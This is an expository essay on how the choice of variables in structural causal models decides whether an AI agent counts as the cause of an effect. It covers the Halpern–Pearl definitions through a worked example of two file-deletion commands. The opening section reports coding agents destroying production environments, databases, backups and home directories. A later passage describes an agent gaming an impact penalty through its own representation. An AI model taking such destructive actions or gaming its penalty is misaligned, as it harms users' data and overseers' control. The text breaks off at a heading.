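# How the choice of variables decides whether an AI agent counts as the cause of an effect

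## What is being asked when an effect is attributed to an AI agent

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that it brought about. In the usual textbook case, Suzy throws a stone at a window, the window breaks, and her throw is an actual cause of the breakage. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, points out that such a claim is about one throw at one time and place, not about what stones do to windows in general. It also depends on what actually happened, since Suzy might have missed and another child might have broken the window instead. People mostly make these claims after the fact, often to decide whom to hold responsible or who should pay.

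General causal claims are about kinds of events. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, gives the example "Truancy causes poor performance in school" and contrasts it with the actual causal claim that Cory's skipping class on Wednesday caused her to miss the test. Neither kind of claim implies the other. Truancy can be bad for pupils in general even if one day's absence did Cory no harm, and a usually harmless kind of event can cause harm on a particular occasion.

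The difference matters when someone attributes damage to an AI agent, which here means a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions in software on its own. In December 2025 a service of Amazon's cloud division went down. The Financial Times, as GeekWire recounted, cited sources who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, had caused the interruption, not AI. Both accounts may be right about the events, but they disagree about which event to call the cause. Amazon added that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not)". This general claim about misconfigured access may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether Kiro's decision was an actual cause of this outage, just as Suzy's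 throw may have broken the window although any child could have thrown the stone. Some claims implicating AI were general too. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents".

Other cases have even more candidate causes. In April 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder blamed the cloud provider Railway more than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, because Railway's interface accepted a destructive command without confirmation and Railway kept the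 backups on the same volume as the data. Users of the social network X blamed PocketOS for giving an agent critical work. In July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI attributed a handful of unexpected file deletions to a mistake by the model GPT-5.6, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. While trying to define a temporary directory, the model had deleted the user's home directory. This happened most often where users had given it full access and were running it without sandbox protections. These cases involve an agent's command, a permission and a missing safeguard, and people can honestly name different ones as the cause.

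### Causal models and interventions

A claim about what caused an outcome usually rests on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Causal models, also known as structural equation models, make those claims precise. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, define a causal model as a pair M = (S, F). The signature S lists the variables and the values each can take. F gives each endogenous variable an equation that computes its value from the values of the other variables. Exogenous variables have no equations, and factors outside the model set their values. An assignment of values to the exogenous variables is called a context. If no variable influences itself through a chain of others, the context and the equations together determine a unique value for every variable.

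The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side determines the left, not the other way round. For example, air pressure determines a barometer's reading, but forcing the needle up does not change the air pressure.

An intervention is the formal counterpart of forcing the needle. To set a variable X to the value x, the modeller replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Solving the new model, M with X ← x, gives the answer to "what if X had been x?" Variables downstream of X may change, but those upstream keep their values because their equations have not changed. In Hitchcock's version of the window story, knocking Suzy's stone out of the air saves the window but does not undo her throw.

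Halpern and Hitchcock address the concern that it is circular to explain causation with a model that already contains causal information. They reply that the equations cover the results of all the interventions the model can represent, whatever actually happened. An equation on which either lightning or a dropped match suffices for a forest fire can hold even if there was no fire. Finding the actual causes also requires the context and a definition that picks causes out of the model, such as Halpern and Pearl's.

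### Two commands to delete the same files

In the example used from here on, an AI agent working on a server issues a command to delete a set of files. A scheduled job, a program that the operating system starts at a fixed time, issues a command to delete the same files. The agent's command arrives first. At the end the files are gone, and either command alone would have been enough to delete them, but nothing else would have.

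Three endogenous variables describe this, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the agent issues its delete command.
- J: the scheduled job issues its delete command.
- L: the files are lost.

One exogenous variable, U, stands for whatever led the agent and the job to act. Its values are pairs (i, j), and the equations are A = i, J = j and L = A ∨ J, where ∨ means "or", so L is 1 if at least one of A and J is 1. The actual context is (1, 1). We can find the consequences of each intervention by substitution.

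| Intervention | A | J | L | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | what actually happened |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | without the agent's command, the job deletes the files |
| J ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | without the job's command, the agent deletes them |
| A ← 0, J ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | with neither command, the files survive |
| L ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | something protects the files, and both commands still go out |

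The context matters too. If somebody had switched the job off that night, the context would have been (1, 0), and under the same equations A ← 0 would have saved the files.

Every line of the table is true of the situation, but the model does not represent the fact that the agent's command arrived first. Swapping A and J leaves the model unchanged, so any definition that counts the agent's command as a cause in this model must also count the job's command. Hitchcock makes this point about two children who throw stones at a window, where either stone would have broken it. The same three-variable model fits both the case where the stones hit at once and the case where one arrives late and flies through an empty frame, although most people judge the two cases differently.

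A modeller who thinks the order matters can add a variable for it, such as whether the job's command found any files left to delete. One who cares only whether the server was safe might merge A and J into a single variable, "some process issued a delete command", and the agent then no longer appears separately. Someone investigating permissions would want a variable for whether the agent should have had access to those files. All of these can be true descriptions of the same evening. But only values of a model's variables can count as causes or effects, so an event without a variable cannot count as a cause. The verdict on the agent may therefore differ between descriptions even when everyone agrees on the facts.

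Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is to some extent subjective, but once someone has chosen them, the world determines which equations relating them are correct, and in principle one can check those equations by intervening. In their example of a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer blames the road design, an educator the poor teaching of drivers, a sociologist the pub beside the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate each. The same is true of the dispute over Kiro. If the outage needed both the loose access controls and the agent's decision, changing either would have prevented it, but someone using a model with a variable for only one of them can identify only that one as a cause.

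### Which changes are the agent's own

Investigators ask about causes after damage has occurred, but designers have to consider them earlier, when they try to build an agent that does its task without side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes this aim in terms borrowed from program specification. A correct run makes the requested change (the postcondition) and leaves everything else as it was (the frame condition). For example, an agent removing a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily.

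An impact measure is a number for how much an agent has changed the world, usually the distance between the present state and some state chosen for comparison, the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a number from the agent's reward. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

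where r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} the state after the action, s′_{t+1} the baseline, d the distance between them and β the weight of the penalty. With a sensible β, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the seconds saved by walking through it, while the penalty for breaking eggs does not outweigh the reward for an omelette.

The baseline can be the agent's starting state, in which case every change from that state counts as an effect. It can also be the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start (the inaction baseline), or if it had done nothing instead of taking its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

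Krakovna and colleagues use a toy restaurant on a grid to show the problem with measuring an agent's effects against the starting state. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can do so equally fast with or without touching the dish. If it is penalised for irreversible departures from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible and the penalty applies no matter who caused the change. On the server, an agent under the same kind of penalty would have a reason to disable the scheduled job. A designer who wants to avoid both deleted files and an agent that interferes with other people's work therefore needs at least a rough account of which changes are the agent's doing.

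The inaction baseline is such an account. It is causal because it compares what happened with what would have happened under an intervention on the agent. It removes the agent's reason to grab the sushi. For the two delete commands, though, it gives an impact of zero once the job's scheduled time has passed, because the files would be gone even if the agent had done nothing. That may not satisfy an administrator searching the logs for what deleted them.

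### Where the variables come from

Computing an inaction baseline requires a prediction of how things would go without the agent, and the agent's world model is an obvious source. A world model is an internal model for predicting how the agent's surroundings change, including in response to its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation, with bounded error, to the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world moves to state s′ when it is in state s and the agent takes action a. Setting a to "do nothing" gives the forecast that the baseline needs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Some models that fit this broader definition cannot provide that forecast. For example,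 a video predictor that doesn't take actions as input averages over whatever people or machines happened to do in the recordings it was trained on.

An agent can have a world model that its designers did not deliberately build. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, failing only somewhat more often than the best possible agent would, an algorithm can recover the environment's approximate transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Their proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. The recovered model gets more accurate as the goals get longer, but its relative error can be large for unlikely outcomes, so it may omit an improbable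 by-product of an action.

The distance d and the forecast both use a description of the world, which can come from very different sources. One option is for people to write it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, has a contract designate the parts of the world that count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for at least one designated part, compared with a null action, and the agent alone cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. People can inspect and dispute the list, but the loss of a file that nobody included could go uncounted.

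Training can also produce the variables. Many world models compress the agent's history of observations and actions into a latent representation, a set of internal quantities that they use to make predictions. Zhu warns against confusing this representation with the true state of the environment, since the two need not correspond one to one. Predicting well doesn't ensure that the representation contains the relevant information either. An encoder that turns every history into the same constant predicts its own next value perfectly but carries no information. In milder cases, a representation keeps what is easy to predict and drops what matters for decisions. No one specifies a variable L in such a model, so it may have nothing that corresponds to the loss of the files.

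An agent that learns its own variables may also have a stake in the result. An engineer at Amazon can have one too, but the engineer's choice of variables is written down, so critics can object to it. In Krakovna and colleagues' formula, the agent's total reward rises whenever d falls. Leaving the files alone lowers d. If designers compute d in the agent's own representation, and the same reward helps shape that representation, then a representation in which the missing files make little difference would also lower d.

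## Testing for a cause once a model is given

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if, with nothing else held fixed, the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts use this simple test for causes, but it fails for the two delete commands. In the model L = A ∨ J, removing either command leaves the other to delete the files. Neither command is therefore a but-for cause, although the files would have survived if neither had gone out.

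The example copies a well-known philosophical case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The agent corresponds to Suzy and the job to Billy. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl give a similar legal example, in which two fires advance on a house and the first to arrive burns it down. They would call that fire the actual cause, and think many juries would too, even if the other fire would certainly have destroyed the house.

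Halpern and Pearl run the but-for test under altered circumstances. If the job had been switched off, the loss of the files would have depended on the agent's command. But the loss would likewise have depended on the job if the agent had stayed idle, so the definition has to restrict which alterations are allowed. Halpern and Pearl published one restriction in 2001 and a stricter one in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. All three versions are called the Halpern–Pearl or HP definition.

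### The conditions of the HP definition

The definition takes a model, a context and a candidate cause X = x, where X can be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** φ depends on X = x under some permitted alteration of the circumstances.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

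AC3 keeps irrelevant details out. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause too. The three versions differ in AC2.

In the 2001 version, the investigator divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and, roughly, whatever lies on the causal path from X to φ. W contains the rest. AC2 then has two parts:

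- (a) There are values x′ for X and w for W such that setting X ← x′ and W ← w makes φ false.
- (b) Setting X back to x while keeping W ← w makes φ true, and φ stays true if any of the variables in Z are also put back to their actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w. Part (b) rules out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

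The 2005 version makes (b) stricter by requiring φ to stay true even when only some of the variables in W take their values from w and the others follow their equations. An example by Hopkins and Pearl prompted the change. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death, because in the contingency where the second man shoots and the third does not, the prisoner dies only if the first man loaded the gun. The 2005 version also requires the prisoner to die when the third man doesn't shoot and the second behaves as he actually did. In that case nobody shoots and the prisoner survives, so loading the gun is not a cause.

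*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) drops (b) and tightens (a). The investigator may freeze any variables in W, but only at their actual values. Part (b) is then unnecessary, because restoring X to x with everything else at its actual value reproduces what happened.

Freezing variables is useful in cases other than Suzy's. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose decisions depend on an applicant's gender both through salary and through a prejudiced view of how reliably the applicant will repay. Someone who wants to know only the effect through salary freezes the perceived reliability and varies gender.

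In all three versions, a witness consists of the set W, the values w, and the alternative value x′ that together establish the cause. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under every version, with a witness in which W is empty, so the versions can disagree only where the but-for test fails. If the outage at Amazon needed both the loose access controls and Kiro's decision, for example, all three versions count both as causes, provided the model has a variable for each. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two.

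### The verdicts in two models of the file deletion

The coarse model is L = A ∨ J. Under the 2005 version, the agent's command is a cause of the loss in this model. If J is in W and set to 0, the files survive when A ← 0, which satisfies (a). When A ← 1, they are lost whether J is 0 or 1, which satisfies (b). The same argument with A and J swapped shows that the job's command is also a cause.

The 2015 version does not allow J ← 0, because J was actually 1. With J frozen at 1, the files are lost whatever the agent does, so A = 1 alone fails AC2. The pair A = 1 and J = 1 passes AC2, because setting both to 0 saves the files with nothing frozen. Neither command passes AC2 alone, so the pair also meets AC3. The cause is therefore the two commands together, and each command is only part of it.

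The refined model adds two variables. AD is 1 if the agent's command does the deleting, and JD is 1 if the job's does:

AD = A, JD = J ∧ ¬AD, L = AD ∨ JD.

The second equation means the job deletes the files only if the agent has not already done so. In the actual context, A, J, AD and L are 1, and JD is 0. The but-for test still fails, because without the agent's command JD becomes 1 and the files are lost anyway.

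Under the 2005 version, the agent's command is still a cause, with the same witness, J ← 0, but the job's command no longer is. Setting A to 0 makes the files depend on J, but it fails (b), which requires the loss to persist when JD is restored to its actual value of 0. With A = 0 and JD = 0, nothing deletes the files. No other choice of W works either. The job can affect the files only through JD, so JD has to stay out of W. Part (a) also requires a contingency in which AD is 0, so restoring JD to 0 always saves the files.

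The 2015 version gives the same result more directly. If JD is frozen at 0 and the agent's command is removed, the files survive. Removing the job's command never saves the files, whichever variables are frozen, because A and AD were both 1.

| Model | Event | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | agent's command, A = 1 | cause (witness: J ← 0, A ← 0) | part of a joint cause (witness: A ← 0, J ← 0, nothing frozen) |
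| Coarse | job's command, J = 1 | cause (witness: A ← 0, J ← 0) | part of the same joint cause |
| Refined | agent's command, A = 1 | cause (witness: J ← 0, A ← 0) | cause (witness: JD frozen at 0, A ← 0) |
| Refined | job's command, J = 1 | not a cause | not a cause |

Halpern and Pearl conclude from the rocks example that to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, one needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. They compare this to evidence in court, such as which side a bullet entered from when the question is whose shot killed a man. On the server, the evidence might be a log entry showing that the job found nothing to delete. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event may be a cause in one model and not in another, and consider this an advantage because people can then argue about which model better represents the situation.

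One objection is that AD and JD build the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl raise it themselves. They first consider a single variable with the values "intact", "shattered as a result of Suzy's rock" and "shattered as a result of Billy's", and concede that it borders on cheating. Separate variables for the hits are better, they think, but might attract the same complaint. So they also give a model based on times. For the server, let D₁ and D₂ stand for whether a deletion takes place when the first and second commands arrive, and G₁ and G₂ for whether the files are gone afterwards:

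D₁ = A, G₁ = D₁, D₂ = J ∧ ¬G₁, G₂ = G₁ ∨ D₂.

At both times, a command deletes the files if they still exist, and deleted files stay deleted. None of these variables records which command deleted the files, yet A = 1 is a cause of G₂ = 1 and J = 1 is not.

This answers the objection for two single commands. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) describes harder cases, in which each competing process consists of several actions and the actions interleave. An example would be two cleanup scripts that take turns deleting parts of the same folder. In such cases, it is unclear how many extra variables the model needs or what their equations should be.

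An extra variable can also make the verdict one-sided in a symmetrical case. Suppose the two commands had arrived at the same instant and deleted the files together. A modeller adds one variable, JO, for "the job alone deletes the files", with JO = J ∧ ¬A and L = A ∨ JO. Both equations are true, but under all three versions the agent's command is now a cause and the job's is not even part of one. If the modeller had instead added a variable for "the agent alone deletes the files", the verdict would be reversed. With variables for all three possibilities (the agent alone, the job alone, both together), each command would be a cause by itself, even under the 2015 version.

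Halpern discusses a version of this example with lightning and a dropped match, and defends the result. He argues that someone who includes only the one variable cares only whether the fire was due to the lightning. That is fair if the modeller has said so openly. But the equations with JO are the refined model's equations with AD left out, so a reader cannot tell from the equations alone whether the agent came first or the commands tied. The reader has to rely on the variable's description, and a company that would rather blame its scheduler than its agent has a reason to prefer one description to another.

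### Excluding far-fetched witnesses

Some witnesses require strange circumstances, and several authors have added normality to the definition to exclude them. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2018) sets out one way to do this. A world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. A normality ordering ranks worlds by how typical they are, though some pairs may be incomparable. Each witness has a witness world, which results from setting X to x′ and W to w. The stricter condition, AC2(a⁺), accepts a witness only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. Investigators may therefore replace something unusual with something usual, but not the reverse. Kahneman and Miller observed that people judge causes in much this way. A more refined approach uses the ordering to grade causes by their most normal witness worlds instead of simply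 accepting or rejecting them.

Suppose the files are lost exactly when the agent issues its command and has permission to delete them, so L = A ∧ P, and that both conditions held. Both are then but-for causes. If such permissions are rare on this server and such commands are common, the world without the permission is more normal than the actual world, so the permission still counts as a cause. The world without the command is less normal than the actual world, so the command no longer counts as a cause. An investigator who thinks that loose permissions are common and destructive commands are rare will conclude the opposite. Two people can therefore agree on the variables, the equations and the facts and still disagree about whether the agent caused the loss.

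The ordering cannot distinguish the agent's command from the job's in the coarse model. Under the 2005 version, both commands have the same witness world, in which neither is sent and the files survive, so any ordering that accepts this world for the agent's command also accepts it for the job's.

In the refined model, the normality ordering can even change whether the agent's command counts as a cause. The 2015 witness holds JD at 0 and removes the agent's command. In the resulting world, the job issues its command and the files are there, but nothing gets deleted. If the ordering ranks such a malfunction below what actually happened, the witness fails AC2(a⁺), and the agent's command is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern rejects a similar witness, in which a train fails to take the left-hand track although the switch is set to the left. The 2005 version has another witness, in which neither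 command goes out and nothing malfunctions between command and deletion. Whether that witness is normal enough depends on how unusual it is for a scheduled job not to run.

### The cost of checking

These models are small enough to check easily by hand. Testing A in the refined model under the 2015 version means choosing whether to freeze each of J, AD and JD, which gives eight combinations. With twenty such variables, there would be about a million combinations. Under the 2005 version, each two-valued variable can be in Z, in W at 0 or in W at 1, so twenty variables give about 3.5 billion contingencies, and condition (b) may require up to a million checks for each.

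Halpern proves that deciding whether a single-variable event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete, which means that a proposed witness is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. His proof turns an arbitrary logical formula into a causal model in which the choice of variables to freeze at 0 decides which of the formula's propositions are false. A witness exists exactly when some choice makes the formula true. If a cause may include several variables, the test must also rule out every smaller cause, and the problem becomes complete for a somewhat larger class, D₁ᴾ. The older versions are harder because the search for a contingency contains a second search through the subsets in (b). Earlier work showed that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the 2001 version and D₂ᴾ-complete for the 2005 version, both one level higher in the standard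 hierarchy.

These results describe the worst case, and practical methods have improved. According to *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025), earlier exact solvers handled only yes-or-no variables and needed all the equations. The paper works with the 2015 version and offers two main methods. One starts with small interventions and extends only the most promising at each step. It needs no equations, but it needs a way to check whether the outcome still occurs after an intervention, such as a simulator or a system that can be experimented on. An investigator who could replay the agent's session on a copy of the server would be able to check this. To pick out the promising interventions, the method also needs a heuristic that scores how close each one comes to preventing the outcome, and someone has to devise it for each kind of problem. The other method works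 backwards from the outcome using the causal graph, which shows which variables depend directly on which.

The methods were tested on a model of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. With ten attackers, the model has over a hundred variables, and the graph-based method found every cause in 1.23 seconds on average, using about 60,000 evaluations of the model. On 300 small random models, adding one false dependence per variable slowed the method but did not make it miss any causes. With up to one true dependence per variable removed, it found exactly the right set of causes in only 40% of the models, and with up to two removed, in 14%. An investigator unsure whether one variable affects another would therefore do better to include the link. All of these methods take the list of variables as an input.

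### Definitions without structural equations

If the verdict depends so much on the model, one might hope for a definition that does without causal models. Halpern and Pass have proposed one. It applies in any framework that can evaluate statements about what would have happened, including David Lewis's, in which one looks at the possible worlds closest to the actual one. An event c is a cause of an outcome e, relative to a set T of allowed conditions, if:

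- c and e both hold;
- T contains a true condition t such that, if c had been false and t true, e would have been false;
- no logically weaker formula in T could take the place of c.

In other words, c is a but-for cause of e given t. The definition requires no equations, but it requires a language in which to state c, e and t. Halpern and Pass assume that this language includes statements that a variable has a particular value. The language and the set T help determine what counts as a cause, as the choice of variables does in a causal model. If T contains only statements such as JD = 0 and combinations of them joined by "and", the definition agrees with the 2015 version on every causal model.

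Other choices of T change the verdicts. When Halpern and Pass add the condition "Suzy's rock did not hit or Billy's did not", which is true because Billy's did not, Billy's throw becomes a cause. The matching condition on the server is AD = 0 ∨ JD = 0, which is true because JD is 0. Their rule for evaluating such a condition in a causal model allows any values that satisfy it, so AD and JD can both be set to 0. The files then survive without the job's command, so that command counts as a cause. If T contains every "or" statement, the definition becomes trivial. For example, "the moon was full or the files survived" is true on a night with a full moon. If that condition is kept but the moon is not full, the files must have survived, so the full moon counts as a cause of their deletion.

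A very narrow T can rule out causes that the HP definition accepts. In an example from Halpern and Pass, Bob runs away from a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse, and the bomb explodes. Under the HP definition, his running away is a cause because he could have stayed and entered the right code. Under the new definition, applied to Lewis's possible worlds with no "or" statements in T, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, running away was not a cause. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but they think the HP result is arguably right for a one-digit code.

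Without equations, one must also decide which possible worlds are closest. In a causal model, removing the job's command leaves everything upstream as it was. In Lewis's framework, the closest world without the job's command might be one in which the administrator never ordered a cleanup, so neither command went out. The files survive in that world, so the job's command counts as a cause. Halpern and Pass can block such backtracking by including the actual context in the condition t, but only if T contains a statement of that context. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) also defines counterfactuals without structural equations, but it too begins by fixing the set of possible outcomes for each world.

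Liu and Belle start from actions instead, using the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and the properties of the world they change. They criticise the HP definition for depending on how one models the domain, and argue that their approach has a uniform way of modelling. Their definition picks out the shortest initial sequence of actions in the history that meets two requirements. The outcome must hold from the end of that sequence onwards, and it must fail to hold if one deletes the sequence from the history, along with any later actions that become impossible as a result.

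For the file deletion, the history is the agent's command followed by the job's. If only the agent's command is removed, the job still deletes the files, so under Liu and Belle's definition the cause is both commands together. They acknowledge that their definition ignores the order of competing events, even though the history records it. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski, which is not based on counterfactuals, counts as causes the action after which the outcome held for good and any actions that made that action possible. Under that definition, the agent's command alone is the cause.

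The modeller still has to decide what counts as one action. Suppose the job has to mount a disk before it can delete anything, and the modeller lists mounting and deleting as separate actions. Removing the agent's command and the mounting makes the job's deletion impossible, so under Liu and Belle's definition the cause is now the agent's command together with the mounting, and no longer includes the job's delete command. They describe the same shift in their example of a robot that picks up and drops fragile objects.

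## Deciding which variables to include

The modeller who added AD and JD to the file deletion model knew what was missing, because a log could show that the agent's command arrived first. Often, though, the only sign of a missing variable is a verdict that looks wrong. Halpern's method for such cases is to look for a second story that fits the same variables and equations, but in which people would pick out different causes. If there is one, the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two stories, and no definition of causation applied to it can give the right verdict on both. The modeller then adds variables that separate the stories and repeats the search.

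### A switch between two routes

An example by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has two possible sources of an outcome, A and B, and a switch S that decides which of them matters:

C = (¬S ∧ A) ∨ (S ∧ B).

C equals A when S is 0 and equals B when S is 1. On the server, A could be the agent's delete command, B the scheduled job's, and S a setting that determines whose commands the server carries out. If A, B and S are all 1, both commands go out, but the server ignores the agent's and executes the job's, and the files are lost (C = 1).

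Under the 2005 version, the ignored command is a cause of the loss. If we put S in W and set it to 0, the files survive without the agent's command, which satisfies (a). With the command they are lost, and they are still lost if S goes back to 1, because then the job deletes them. So (b) holds too. Halpern thinks normality doesn't help here, since all the worlds seem equally normal.

The 2015 version does somewhat better. It does not allow S ← 0 as a contingency, so A = 1 is not a cause by itself. But A = 1 and S = 1 together are a cause, because setting both to 0 saves the files and setting only one to 0 does not. When Halpern introduced this version, he wrote that it handles Spohn's example without extra variables. That is true only if being part of a cause doesn't count as being a cause, and he remarks in the same paper that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts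 of causes.

In Halpern's second story, B is the switch. When B is 1, either A or S is enough for C. When B is 0, C requires A without S:

C = (B ∧ (A ∨ S)) ∨ (¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S).

This device is less natural, but someone could build it, and its equation gives the same result as Spohn's for all eight combinations of A, B and S. In the actual case B is 1, and A and S are each sufficient for the effect, much like the two delete commands in the coarse model, so calling A a cause now seems reasonable.

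To distinguish the stories, Halpern adds a variable for each way C can come about. For Spohn's story, these are D = ¬S ∧ A and E = S ∧ B, with C = D ∨ E. For the second story, they are D′ = B ∧ (A ∨ S) and E′ = ¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S, with C = D′ ∨ E′.

In the model with D and E, A can affect C only through D, which was actually 0. For C to depend on A, the contingency must also set E to 0. Condition (b) then requires C to keep its actual value when D is returned to 0, and it doesn't. Under the 2015 version, S = 1 becomes a cause by itself, with D held at 0, so the pair A = 1 and S = 1 is no longer minimal and A is no longer even part of a cause. In the other model, A works through D′, which was actually 1, so C keeps its value when D′ is restored to 1.

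| Variables | A = 1 | B = 1 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, S, C | 2005: cause; 2015: part of a joint cause with S | cause in both versions | 2005: cause; 2015: part of a joint cause with A |
| the same, with D and E | not a cause, nor part of one | cause in both versions | cause in both versions |
| the same, with D′ and E′ | 2005: cause; 2015: part of a joint cause with S | cause in both versions | 2005: cause; 2015: part of a joint cause with A |

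The first and last rows are identical, so the small model's verdicts already fit the stranger of the two stories, and the model was not neutral between them. An investigator who used it for the server would have blamed the agent for a command that the server never ran.

### A lamp and a vote

Brad Weslake's lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on when at least two switches match:

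L = (A = B) ∨ (B = C) ∨ (A = C).

In the actual case, switch A is at 1 and the other two switches are at −1. A matches neither, yet the 2005 version counts its position as a cause of the lamp being on, because if B were at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. In the second story, the lamp is on when at least one of the three positions has no switch in it. This condition is equivalent to the one in the first story, but A's position now seems to matter more. Halpern adds variables TWO(i), "at least two switches are at i", for the first story, and NOT(i), "no switch is at i", for the second. Under the 2005 version, A stops being a cause with the TWO variables and remains one with the NOT variables. Under the 2015 version, A isn't a cause in the model without these added variables, but it becomes one with the NOT variables. Adding variables can therefore create causes as well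 as remove them.

Clark Glymour and colleagues describe a ranch where five people vote on whether to stay at the campfire (0) or go on a round-up (1). If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first person's vote decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go. If the model includes only the votes A₁ to A₅ and the outcome O, all five votes are causes under the 2005 version, including the three against going. Under the 2015 version, only A₁ is a cause, although Halpern's intuition is that A₁ and A₂ both caused the outcome.

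Halpern gets that answer by adding a variable for each rule. M₁, M₂ and M₃ each equal the outcome their rule gives, 0 or 1, if the rule applies, and 2 if it does not. The equation becomes O = M₁ if M₁ ≠ 2, otherwise M₂ if M₂ ≠ 2, otherwise M₃. All three versions now count exactly the first two votes as causes. For A₂ under the 2015 version, the witness holds M₂ at 2. If the second person had voted 0, the second rule would have applied and sent everyone on the round-up anyway, but holding M₂ at 2 keeps that rule from applying, so the majority keeps them at the campfire. Halpern also constructs a different pair of rules that yields the same outcome for every possible vote. With variables for those rules, the 2005 version again counts all five votes as causes.

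### A variable in place of a new definition

The loaded-gun example that prompted the 2005 version uses the equation D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where D is the prisoner's death, A is the loading of the first gun, B is the firing of that gun, which didn't happen, and C is the third man's fatal shot. The 2001 version counts the loading as a cause in this model, but Halpern shows that changing the model can fix this without changing the definition. The new model adds a variable E = A ∧ B, so that D = E ∨ C. The loading can now affect the death only through E, which was actually 0. Condition (b) of the 2001 version, though weaker than its 2005 counterpart, still requires the prisoner to die when E is set back to 0. The prisoner survives in that case if the third man doesn't shoot, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

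Adding variables works in general for causes that consist of one event. Halpern proves that whenever such an event is a cause under the 2001 version but not the 2005 version, adding certain variables makes it no longer a cause under the 2001 version, without changing how the old variables depend on one another. His construction removes one witness at a time, so it may need a new variable for each. The new variables can be strange. For the gun, the construction adds one that is almost identical to E, except that it is 0 when all three men do their part. The analyst may also not be free to add variables. When Beer and colleagues analysed software errors with the HP definition, the program's specification determined the variables, and in some of their cases only the 2005 condition gave the intuitive answer.

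The gun's equation also appears in engineering. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies the definitions to fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure to failures of its parts through "and" and "or" gates. Its example is a canal lock in Utrecht where the public watch an underwater camera and ring a doorbell when fish are waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act. Suppose the electricity and the public failed but the operator did not. The 2001 version counts the public's failure as a cause of the lock staying shut, unless the tree has a separate node for "no alert".

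Caltais and colleagues call this sensitivity a feature, because such a node stands for an event that can go wrong on its own, perhaps for a reason the engineers overlooked. They also prove that in these trees the 2015 definition's verdicts on the basic failures depend only on which combinations of those failures bring the system down, so adding intermediate gates can't change the verdicts as long as the combinations stay the same. This result doesn't cover the refined model of the file deletion, because its equation JD = J ∧ ¬AD contains a "not".

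### What an added variable commits the modeller to

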